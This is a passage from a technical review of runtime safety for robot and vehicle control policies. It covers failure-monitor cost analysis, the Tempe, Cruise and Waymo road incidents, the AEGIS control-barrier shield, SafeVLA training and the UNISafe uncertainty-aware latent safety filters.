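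The following calculation is an extension of RESCUE's formula and does not come from the paper. Suppose each failure causes damage worth D resets unless an alarm prevents it, and let g be the share of failures in which it does. Assume also that successful attempts and emergency stops cause no damage. Preventing damage adds g × D to the benefit of stopping for each failure. C_never rises too, by [p / (1 − p)] × D, because each completed task still involves some failed attempts. The new break-even rate is:

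f*(D) = [p / (1 − p)] × [d × c × (T_f − t_d) + g × D] / (Δ + C_never + [p / (1 − p)] × D)

In this formula, C_never is the original value, 0.297, and the last term updates it. The table applies the formula to the gripper monitor with OpenVLA-OFT. Its last three columns give the break-even false-alarm rate if all, half or none of the alarms in failing rollouts come early enough to prevent the damage.

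| Damage per failure (resets) | Updated C_never | All in time | Half in time | None in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 6.2% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 10.9% | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 1.89 | 49.8% | 25.1% | 0.4% |

At its actual false-alarm rate of 7.25%, the monitor would become worth using once each failure did damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets if every true alarm came in time, or about 1.3 resets if half did. So the paper's negative result could reverse even if each failure did less than one reset's worth of damage.

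If no alarm comes in time, expensive damage makes stopping less worthwhile, because each false alarm replaces an attempt that would have succeeded with a new one that might break something. C_never needs updating for the same reason. With the old value, the break-even rate for damage worth ten resets would be 114%, which is impossible. With the updated value, the rate approaches g as damage becomes more expensive, and never exceeds it in this example.

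*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about sensitivity without quantifying damage. Its monitor, FIPER, has one score for unfamiliar observations and another for uncertainty about the next actions. Raising an alarm only when both are high avoids many false alarms and still predicts 91% of failures. The paper suggests that raising an alarm when either score is high may be better if failures could endanger people or damage expensive items. Under the extended formula, the additional alarms must also come before the damage.

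## Three road incidents in which detection was not enough

In RESCUE's cost test, a false alarm led to little more than a reset. On a public road, braking unnecessarily can cause a crash, and failing to brake can kill someone. Automated vehicles keep detailed logs, and their software usually has separate parts for perceiving objects, predicting their movement and planning a path, so investigators can often trace which step went wrong. This is harder with a VLA policy that turns images into actions in a single network. In the three incidents below, the software detected an object, a collision or a dark traffic light, but then responded wrongly or too late.

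### Tempe, 2018: a second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo XC90, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The table summarizes the car's data from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency.

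| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Driving along the next lane or standing still |
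| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |

The radar detected the woman from about 350 feet away, so monitoring worked, but diagnosis failed. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without a record of her moving across the road, it used default predictions, in which unknown objects stay where they are and vehicles and bicycles follow their lane. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, that might not have been enough, because by default it did not predict that pedestrians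 would cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict this only by tracking someone consistently as a pedestrian.

The next problem was how the software decided to act. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. If the danger remained, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. If it would not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

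Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the delay because false alarms would make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The delay works much like a higher alarm threshold. If sensor errors often disappear within a second, waiting that long filters many of them out, but at 43 mph the car travels 63 feet in that time. The concern about false alarms was reasonable. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. These figures don't show how many of those drivers were surprised by unnecessary braking, but they do suggest that braking hard in traffic is risky.

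The software relied on the operator to respond during the delay, but did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the crash. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully no later than 1.9 seconds after leaving a curve, which was about two seconds before impact. The software detected the emergency 0.8 seconds after that deadline, so even an alert at the start of the delay would have come too late for the operator to stop the car before it reached the woman.

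Besides the delay, the 5 m/s³ limit on how quickly braking could increase also restricted the car. Under that limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within both limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, or to about 22 or 23 mph with the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash. The car would have needed to predict the woman's path earlier to avoid hitting her.

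The Volvo's own emergency braking could have served as an independent shield. Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

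The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one a few months before the crash. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

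Uber stopped testing on public roads and resumed in December 2018 with two operators per car. It removed action suppression, allowed hard braking even when this could only reduce the impact of a collision, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and took into account that pedestrians might cross anywhere. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this does not show that the car could do without action suppression at 45 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is encouraging, although the engineers already knew which case the software had to handle.

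Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. One fatal crash in 50,000 trips is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in two million. This range assumes the trips were comparable, but the software was still under development. One crash is also not enough to judge whether action suppression did more harm than good overall. That would require knowing how many false emergencies it had filtered out and what would have happened if the cars had braked for them.

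### San Francisco, 2023: a pullover after the wrong diagnosis

Unlike Uber's software, which was too slow to act on a hazard, a driverless taxi in San Francisco acted almost immediately and made a pedestrian's injuries worse. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the taxi, operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

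Cruise (2024) commissioned and published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. A commentary from Stanford CIS (2024) describes Exponent as known for working with defendants. The annex is heavily redacted but still quite specific about what went wrong after the impact.

The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software detected the collision. The software estimated the point of impact from the positions of objects it had tracked just before. By then the pedestrian was so close that the car blocked most of her from its lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light. These sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly located the impact on the side of the car.

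The diagnosis determined the response, as it does in RoboBRIDGE. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side collision, the software chose a less drastic response, which was to pull over in the outermost lane. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, started moving again 0.05 seconds later and reached 7.7 mph.

Better object recognition would not have prevented this. Exponent found that the software had stopped classifying the pedestrian consistently, but that this did not affect the response. After a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. It had no similar safeguard for uncertainty about where the person was.

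A mistake in the car's map also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software treated the position as unacceptable. Either a correct diagnosis or a correct map might have kept the car from moving.

The pedestrian's body obstructed the car's movement, and one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. A system for detecting vehicle malfunctions registered this mismatch 5.8 seconds after the impact and triggered a stop, which took another three seconds. Without that stop, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The system did not detect that anyone was underneath, but stopping because of the abnormal motion was safer than the car's response to the collision diagnosis.

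Philip Koopman (2024), a researcher in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving again. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Pulling over is a prepared fallback meant to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", but a fallback that is sensible after a sensor fault can be dangerous after a collision. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen such a quick pullover partly because its stranded cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic.

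Waiting a few more seconds in a traffic lane would have carried little risk compared with moving a car with a person underneath. But waiting does not guarantee a correct decision. One remote worker reported seeing the pedestrian land on the car's hood and hearing bumps, yet Cruise's incident team first rated the crash as minor because of a description from remote assistance. So a remote check would need a clear rule, such as keeping the car still until someone has established where the pedestrian is. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also recommends remote confirmation, and adds that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging.

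Whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her is disputed. Exponent concludes that it might not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. This is hard to accept, because Exponent's own calculation shows that the car could have stopped in time if the software had requested braking 0.78 seconds before the impact. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the impact, which left more than two seconds to react. Even earlier, the software had the Nissan and the pedestrian on converging paths, but it checked only whether either would enter the taxi's path, not whether they would hit each other. Koopman points out that the taxi had been accelerating towards the pedestrian while she was still crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Exponent is more convincing on human drivers, who would probably have needed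 longer to react than the situation allowed.

Quinn Emanuel mainly investigated what Cruise told the authorities. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise intended to mislead them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said this was partly because it had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. It then halted its driverless operations in the state and recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and the company later cut its workforce by 24%.

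Cruise described the crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. That figure does not measure how often the software misjudged a collision, because the software could have made the same wrong diagnosis in collisions that hurt no one. Measuring that would require looking at other collisions, particularly those in which the car lost track of what it had hit.

### San Francisco, 2025: too many requests for help

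Waiting for remote staff works only if someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers at its peak and knocked out many traffic lights. News reports showed Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark intersections, adding to the congestion.

Waymo said a few days later that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut caused a sharp rise in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some of the answers. Waymo did not say how many cars were waiting at once. This account comes from the company, unlike the findings on the Tempe crash, which came from the NTSB.

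The cars had detected the dark lights and diagnosed them correctly. The failure came from the rule for when to ask for help, combined with the limited number of people available to give it. Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A request from one car at one broken light adds little work, but the load rises when one event makes hundreds of cars ask at once.

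An invented example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a company has 800 cars and ten remote helpers, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The helpers can handle 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends a request once every two hours, so about seven arrive per minute. If requests arrive independently, more than 20 will come in the same minute only about once every three months. The company could reasonably conclude that ten helpers are enough.

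Now a power cut makes each car request help after every ten minutes of driving. With all 800 cars moving, about 80 requests would arrive per minute, four times as many as the helpers can answer. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that new requests fall to 20 a minute. At that point, only 200 cars are driving, and the other 600 are standing still for about half an hour at a time. Doubling the number of helpers would still leave 400 cars stationary.

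This can happen even when each car's threshold for asking for help is well calibrated. Calibration does not limit how many cars ask at the same time, and recordings from ordinary days contain no citywide power cut. An engineer would have to test the whole fleet against an event that affects many cars at once, and set a separate limit on how many cars can be waiting for help. The cars would also need a way to wait safely outside intersections.

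Waymo paused its service during the power cut and had its cars pull over and park before returning them to their depots. It then said it would improve its emergency procedures and give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. More decisive cars would send fewer requests, which would shorten the queue but also mean fewer human checks on the software's decisions. The change is therefore safe only if the cars judge these intersections well enough on their own.

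The same trade-off affects the recommendation for Cruise. Collisions with pedestrians are rare and mostly unrelated to each other, so a company can reasonably require every car that has one to wait for human help. A dark traffic light is less dangerous, but an outage can affect a whole city, and if every car has to wait, the stopped cars can block the streets, including for emergency vehicles.

The 7,000 crossings do not establish how reliable the cars are at dark intersections. Waymo's figure does not show how many attempts failed or were delayed, or what share of crossings needed human confirmation. All the crossings took place during the same power cut, so they are weak evidence of how the fleet would cope with another kind of citywide disruption, such as an earthquake or the loss of the mobile network that connects the cars to their helpers.

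## A shield that limits a robot's commands near obstacles (VLSA-AEGIS)

A shield can correct an unsafe command in under a millisecond, before it reaches the motors, whereas a car that requests permission from a remote helper may wait for minutes. The shield checks every command, so it needs no alarm or diagnosis, but it does need the obstacle's position and a rule for how fast the robot may approach.

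*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, a shield that engineers can add to an existing VLA policy without retraining it. Its rule for approaching obstacles comes with a mathematical proof. Cameras and a vision-language model locate the obstacle, and most of the remaining problems arise in this step.

### Limiting the speed of approach

The rule uses a control barrier function, a number h that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a gripper near an obstacle, h can be the distance between them minus a keep-out distance. The shield only lets through commands that satisfy:

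dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is the margin's rate of change, which is negative when the gripper approaches, and α is a constant that the engineer chooses. The gripper may approach quickly from far away but must slow down as the margin shrinks. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Barrier Functions* that an earlier version of the rule did not let the margin shrink at all. That version would stop a gripper from moving closer to an obstacle even on the other side of the room.

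Suppose a gripper is 0.20 m from a cup of tea with a keep-out distance of 0.05 m, so the margin is 0.15 m. With α at 2 per second, the gripper may approach at up to 0.30 m/s. If the policy outputs 0.50 m/s, the shield reduces this to 0.30 m/s. At a distance of 0.10 m, the margin is 0.05 m and the limit is 0.10 m/s. If the policy keeps commanding speeds above the limit, the margin shrinks by about 86% every second but never reaches zero.

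The shield changes the policy's command, u_policy, as little as the rule allows. It chooses the permitted command u that minimises the squared difference ‖u − u_policy‖². If the policy's command is 0.50 m/s towards the cup and 0.20 m/s sideways, the shield cuts the speed towards the cup to 0.30 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the gripper can still move past the cup. But if the cup is directly between the gripper and its target, the command may have no sideways part. The gripper then slows almost to a halt in front of the cup, which is safe but does not complete the task.

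Ames and colleagues prove that if a system starts in the safe set, where h is at least zero, and always satisfies the rule, it stays there. If noise pushes it out, the rule brings it back. The proof applies to the system as the software models it, so it holds for a real robot only if the arm moves as commanded, the motors can carry out a command that satisfies the rule, and the software calculates h from the true distance.

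The last condition is easy to break. Suppose the cameras overestimate the distance to the cup by 6 cm:

| True distance | Speed limit with the correct distance | Estimated distance | Speed limit with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 0.30 m/s | 0.26 m | 0.42 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.16 m | 0.22 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0 | 0.11 m | 0.12 m/s |
| 0 (contact) | no approach allowed | 0.06 m | 0.02 m/s |

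The gripper can enter the keep-out zone at 0.12 m/s and touch the cup at 0.02 m/s, even though every command obeys the rule. The rule does not push the gripper back out, because the calculated margin is still positive. With an error of less than 5 cm, the gripper would enter the zone but stop short of the cup. The keep-out distance should therefore exceed the largest error the engineer expects from the cameras.

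### From an instruction to an obstacle

AEGIS finds an obstacle by giving a vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, the robot's instruction and a camera image. It prompts the model to name only the object most likely to obstruct the robot's motion. For the arm that has to put a cup on a shelf, the answer might be "clear glass vase". An object detector then searches the image for the vase, and AEGIS uses depth measurements from two sides to turn that part of the image into a cloud of points in space.

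The software discards points in this cloud that lie outside the workspace, then the 20% farthest from the centre, and then everything except the largest cluster. It fits the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining points. A second ellipsoid, with half-axes of 6, 12 and 11 cm, represents the gripper. The margin h is based on the gap between the two. To calculate h, the software places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and measures the distance from that plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. It adjusts the plane as the gripper moves, because a badly placed plane underestimates the gap and slows the gripper unnecessarily.

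Hu and colleagues set α to 10, which makes the shield intervene late. A gripper approaching at 0.2 m/s does not have to slow down until the gap is less than 2 cm. This preserves more of the policy's behaviour than a smaller α would, but leaves little room for errors or delays. At 20 commands per second, the gripper can use up at most half of the remaining gap before the next check. If the robot held each command for longer than a tenth of a second, the gripper could use up all of it.

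Calculating the safe command takes 0.36 milliseconds, about 1/47 of the time the policy needs. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that a vision-language model like this one is too slow to keep up with the control loop, so it picks the obstacle only at the start of a rollout, and the shield cannot track an obstacle that moves. If somebody bumps the table and the vase slides three centimetres, the shield still protects the vase's old position. The paper proposes finding the robot's target from the policy's own attention, the weights that determine which parts of its input it uses most.

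The prompt asks the model for only one object, which is another serious limitation. If the model names the vase, the shield won't keep the arm from hitting a lamp on the other side. The prompt also asks for the most likely obstruction, which may not be the worst thing to hit. The model could name a cardboard box directly in the way instead of a vase at the edge of the path.

### Fewer collisions, but not none

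Hu and colleagues built the SafeLIBERO benchmark from the LIBERO tasks, with obstacles that interfere with the robot's work. It has 32 scenarios and 1,600 rollouts. The table compares π0.5 with and without AEGIS when the robot can move and rotate its gripper.

| Task group | No collision, π0.5 | No collision, with AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 | Task success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
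| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The shield reduces the share of rollouts with a collision from 83% to 31%. Success also rises in three of the four groups. Without the shield, the robot often knocks over an obstacle, which can then hide the object the robot needs.

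The larger gains reported in the abstract, 59 percentage points in collision avoidance and 17 in success, come from a version of the test in which the robot cannot rotate its gripper. This restriction lowers the success rate of π0.5 alone to 50.9% but barely affects the shielded policy, which reaches 68.1%. Most of the additional gain in success therefore comes from a weaker baseline.

AEGIS makes success less likely on the long tasks. Hu and colleagues observe that avoiding an obstacle can take the gripper to positions that are rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high ones. The policy may then behave erratically and never get back to the task. Errors also compound this way in policies without a shield, but here the shield causes the first deviation.

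The paper reports collision and success rates separately, but the averages imply that the robot completed the task without hitting anything in at least 36% of rollouts with AEGIS and at most 17% without it. The shield would help less on a table with fewer objects in the way. Hu and colleagues also tested AEGIS on a real Franka arm, with two tasks and two obstacle arrangements for each. They present the results in a video, which shows that the method can work outside simulation but not how reliably.

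Despite the safety guarantee, collisions occurred in 31% of rollouts. Hu and colleagues attribute these mainly to perception errors. The vision-language model picks the wrong object, the detector puts it in the wrong place, or the clean-up removes points that belong to it. For example, the farthest 20% of the points on a long-necked vase may well include the top of the neck. Glass is also difficult for many depth cameras. The shield covers only the gripper, so the elbow or forearm can still hit something.

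They also plot h during a rollout, find that it stays positive, and take this as confirmation that the shield works. The plot confirms the control calculation, but h depends on the estimated positions and shapes. In the cup of tea example, the calculated margin would also have stayed positive until the gripper touched the cup.

### Corrected commands as a warning sign

The number of commands a shield has to correct may be a poor sign of whether the task is failing. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested this on three policies in simulation, using simpler limits on the position and speed of each joint. How often a policy's commands exceeded the speed limits predicted failure poorly, with a ROC-AUC between 0.41 and 0.69. One policy, ACT, failed in 38% of rollouts, mostly with movements that looked physically normal but did not accomplish the task. How often the commands changed direction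 predicted failure much better, with a ROC-AUC between 0.79 and 0.93.

Control barrier functions also take the obstacle into account, so their corrections may be more informative than Gupta's speed violations. But a robot that carries the cup smoothly to the wrong shelf would trigger neither kind of limit, so a robot with a shield still needs a monitor.

Gupta reports that enforcing the limits did not significantly reduce task success. However, ACT's success rate fell from 62% to 56%, and 50 rollouts per condition are too few to rule out a substantial drop.

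### Separate guardrails or a safer policy

AEGIS leaves the policy unchanged. If π0.5 tends to steer the arm into the vase, it will keep doing so, and the shield has to correct it each time. The alternative is to train the policy to avoid the vase.

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for safeguards separate from the robot's policy. They write that training can make a policy's typical behaviour safer, but leaves nothing to stop the robot if the policy fails in an unfamiliar situation. Serious accidents are also rare in training data, so a policy has little chance to learn from them. Engineers can test and update a separate layer without retraining the policy, and all commands have to pass through it. Uber's decision to switch off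 the Volvo's emergency braking in Tempe is the kind of bypass they want to prevent.

They do not think a shield like AEGIS is enough, however. A filter that uses only distances cannot detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous. They therefore propose two gates, one that rejects unsuitable plans and one that limits commands, with monitors supplying information to both.

In one example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks in. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan in its gripper. The monitor could instead increase the keep-out distance that a control barrier function uses around the child from 0.3 m to 1.0 m, and the robot could slow down and put the pan somewhere farther away.

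The example is hypothetical, and the paper presents no experiments. It makes a good case that training alone provides no independent check, but does not show that separate guardrails are "necessary" for every robot. Kim, Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a guardrail may not be independent if it uses a large pretrained model. AEGIS relies on one to choose the obstacle, and π0.5 is built on another. If their training data overlap, both might fail to recognize the same unusual object. A large model can also make a guardrail slow. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that a delay can make even a correct safety decision useless.

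The best-known attempt to train safety into a VLA policy is *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, in simulated homes. The robot earns rewards for completing its task and incurs costs for unsafe behaviour, such as collisions in narrow corners, damage to fragile objects or contact with a hot stove. Training maximises the expected reward under the condition that:

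expected total cost per rollout ≤ b

A weight λ sets how much the costs count against the rewards. Training raises λ while the average cost is above the limit b and lowers it when the average cost is below b. In one test, adjusting λ this way gave a higher success rate than any fixed weight that met the same limit.

The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning to improve task success only.

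| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per rollout, FLaRe | Cost per rollout, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Summed over the three tasks, the cost falls by 84%, and success rises by about three percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues had set the limit b to 20% of FLaRe's cost, so they were aiming for a reduction of about 80%. A stricter limit of 10% lowered the cost further but may have slightly reduced success.

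The limit applies to the average, so a single rollout can still be very bad. Zhang and colleagues do report that SafeVLA eliminated rollouts with a cost above 10, but this is hard to reconcile with an average cost of 8.1 on the third task, unless the result refers to the easier tasks.

The results on tasks that were practically impossible to complete are more convincing. FLaRe kept trying and had an average cost of 71.7, mostly from behaviour like repeated collisions. SafeVLA's cost was 2.2, because it usually explored cautiously for a while and then mostly stopped moving. A shield would probably have prevented some of FLaRe's collisions, but it would not have made the robot stop trying.

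SafeVLA's learned behaviour depends on the hazards it encounters in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in simple rooms without the special hazards, its cost on the first task was 5.0 instead of 1.9. Changing the colours in the test scenes raised the cost of picking up an object from 0.4 to 1.8, even though colour doesn't affect whether a collision is dangerous. The higher cost was still well below FLaRe's in unchanged scenes.

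Newer work criticises both approaches. *SafeDojo* (2026) argues that runtime interventions do not teach the policy to avoid safety costs over a long task. AEGIS's results on the long tasks fit this criticism, since the shield avoided many collisions but left the policy in situations it could not handle. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises SafeVLA-style training because penalties on the average cost often leave some violations or make the robot overly cautious. Despite its name, ShieldVLA also changes the policy through training. It estimates from camera images which situations are still safe, rewards task progress in those situations, and trains the policy to recover when it gets close to an unsafe one. Over five benchmarks, its safety costs were on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

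The results for AEGIS and SafeVLA are not directly comparable because they come from different robots, tasks and measures. But the two methods are compatible, and Kim, Chen and colleagues describe guardrails as a complement to retraining. They would like policies to learn not to propose actions that a guardrail will reject. Training a policy together with its shield would also address AEGIS's problem on long tasks, because the policy would have practice in continuing after a correction.

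A shield is the better last line of defence for a vase at a known position, because its limit applies to every command and engineers can check the calculation. The danger of knocking a knife off the edge of a table, one of the hazards in SafeVLA's training, is much harder to represent with an ellipsoid. A shield against such hazards would have to predict what an action will lead to, which is what filters built on learned predictions are designed to do.

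## Shields that rely on a learned prediction model (UNISafe)

A shield like AEGIS works because a collision is easy to express as a distance. When a robot pulls a block out of a Jenga tower, however, the gripper must touch the tower, so a keep-out distance would rule out the task. Whether the tower falls depends on friction and on how the weight rests on each block. Similarly, the risk of spilling a drink depends on how full the cup is and how fast the robot tilts it. These failures are easy to recognize in a video, but it is hard to write a formula that predicts them, so a latent safety filter learns to predict them from recordings.

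### Computing when failure becomes unavoidable

The filter uses a world model that compresses camera images into a latent state z, which is a list of numbers. The model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and a proposed action a. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labeled recordings, is positive if the situation is safe and negative if a failure has already happened.

The classifier alone would react too late, because a tower can be past saving while it is still standing. Reachability analysis calculates from which states the robot can still avoid failure. It gives each state a safety value:

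V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)}

This is the lowest safety margin the robot will reach from z if it always takes the safest action. Suppose the arm is pushing against a vase, and ℓ is 1 while the vase stands and −1 once it has fallen. If the vase has tilted so far that it will fall whatever the arm does, every next state has a value of −1, so V is already −1. If the vase has tilted only slightly, another push leads to the state where it must fall, but pulling back leads to a safe state with a value of 1. V takes the maximum over actions, so it is 1. The filter can let the robot get this far but has to block the next push.

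The same calculation produces a backup policy, which always picks the action with the highest V(z′). Reinforcement learning approximates both the value and the backup policy inside the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to topple thousands of real towers to learn them. During a rollout, the filter predicts the result of the policy's next action. If V(z′) is above a small margin, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over for that step, whereas AEGIS changes a command as little as possible.

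### Uncertainty as a second hazard

The predictions can be badly wrong where training data are scarce. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car heading for a forbidden region that it never entered in the training data. The world model predicts that the car will jump out of the region to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction lets the car drive on.

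Their filter, UNISafe, treats the model's uncertainty as a hazard in its own right. It uses an ensemble of small networks (five for the robot arm), each of which predicts a probability distribution over the next internal state. The uncertainty is:

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

H measures how spread out a distribution is. Suppose a block sometimes slips and sometimes holds, and the recordings contain many examples of both. The networks all predict the same spread, so the two terms are equal and u is 0. If the recordings contain nothing similar, the networks' predictions differ, so their average is more spread out than the individual predictions and u is large. u therefore measures uncertainty from missing data and excludes uncertainty from chance.

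UNISafe replaces ℓ(z) in the safety value with min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}, where ε is a threshold and κ a positive constant. A prediction with u above ε then counts as a failure, as a fallen tower does. Because the new term enters the recursion, the filter also avoids states from which every sequence of actions leads to something the model cannot predict.

UNISafe sets the uncertainty threshold ε by conformal prediction. For Jenga, it used 30 held-out rollouts, computed the 90th percentile of uncertainty across the steps of each, and set ε to the 28th smallest of these 30 values. If a new rollout is exchangeable with the held-out ones, it has at least a 90% chance of keeping at least 90% of its steps below ε. Using each rollout's maximum uncertainty instead would have covered every step, but in practice it set ε so high that the filter missed unfamiliar movements. As with SAFE's threshold, this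 calibration limits false alarms but not how many unfamiliar movements the filter misses.

### Toppled blocks and Jenga towers

In simulation, a robot arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block comes to rest on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with a plain latent filter, which has the same design but ignores uncertainty. They tested a policy trained by reinforcement learning (DreamerV3) and a diffusion policy. The hard setting varies the blocks' size, weight and friction. Each cell gives the share of successes, then the share of failures; the remaining rollouts ran out of time.

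| Policy and setting | No filter | Plain filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, normal | 58% / 41% | 68% / 30% | 72% / 20% |
| Diffusion policy, normal | 52% / 44% | 42% / 51% | 57% / 15% |
| DreamerV3, hard | 48% / 52% | 51% / 49% | 64% / 22% |
| Diffusion policy, hard | 17% / 58% | 18% / 62% | 38% / 31% |

UNISafe has the most successes and the fewest failures in every row, while the plain filter increases failures with the diffusion policy. UNISafe also interferes much more, replacing about 38% of the actions in the first row, compared with 7% for the plain filter. With the diffusion policy in the normal setting, the share of rollouts that ran out of time rose from 4% to 28%.

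In a further test with the simulated car, accounting for uncertainty helped most when the training data contained few recordings of dangerous situations, which are expensive to collect on a real robot. The car had to avoid an obstacle, and the training data contained 1,000 safe drives plus a varying number of random ones, a few of which ended in a crash. With ten random drives, UNISafe distinguished safe from doomed states with a balanced accuracy of 93%, against 79% for the plain filter. With 500 or more, both reached 97%.

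For the real Jenga test, the team recorded 720 rollouts on a Franka arm, 90 of them failures. They then replayed the actions from 50 rollouts that had toppled the tower, with either the plain filter or UNISafe running. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the plain filter and in 8% with UNISafe. The plain filter had a larger safety margin (0.2 instead of 0.05) because its safety values were too optimistic. If anything, this favors the plain filter, since a larger margin makes it intervene sooner. The bigger weakness is that every replayed rollout had originally failed, so a filter that froze the arm might have done just as well. The test therefore doesn't show how often UNISafe would disrupt an attempt that would have succeeded.

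Seo and colleagues also describe a version that stops the robot if even the backup policy's action has uncertainty above ε. In their examples, a Jenga block of a different colour did not trigger the stop, but a scene very unlike the training data did.

### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

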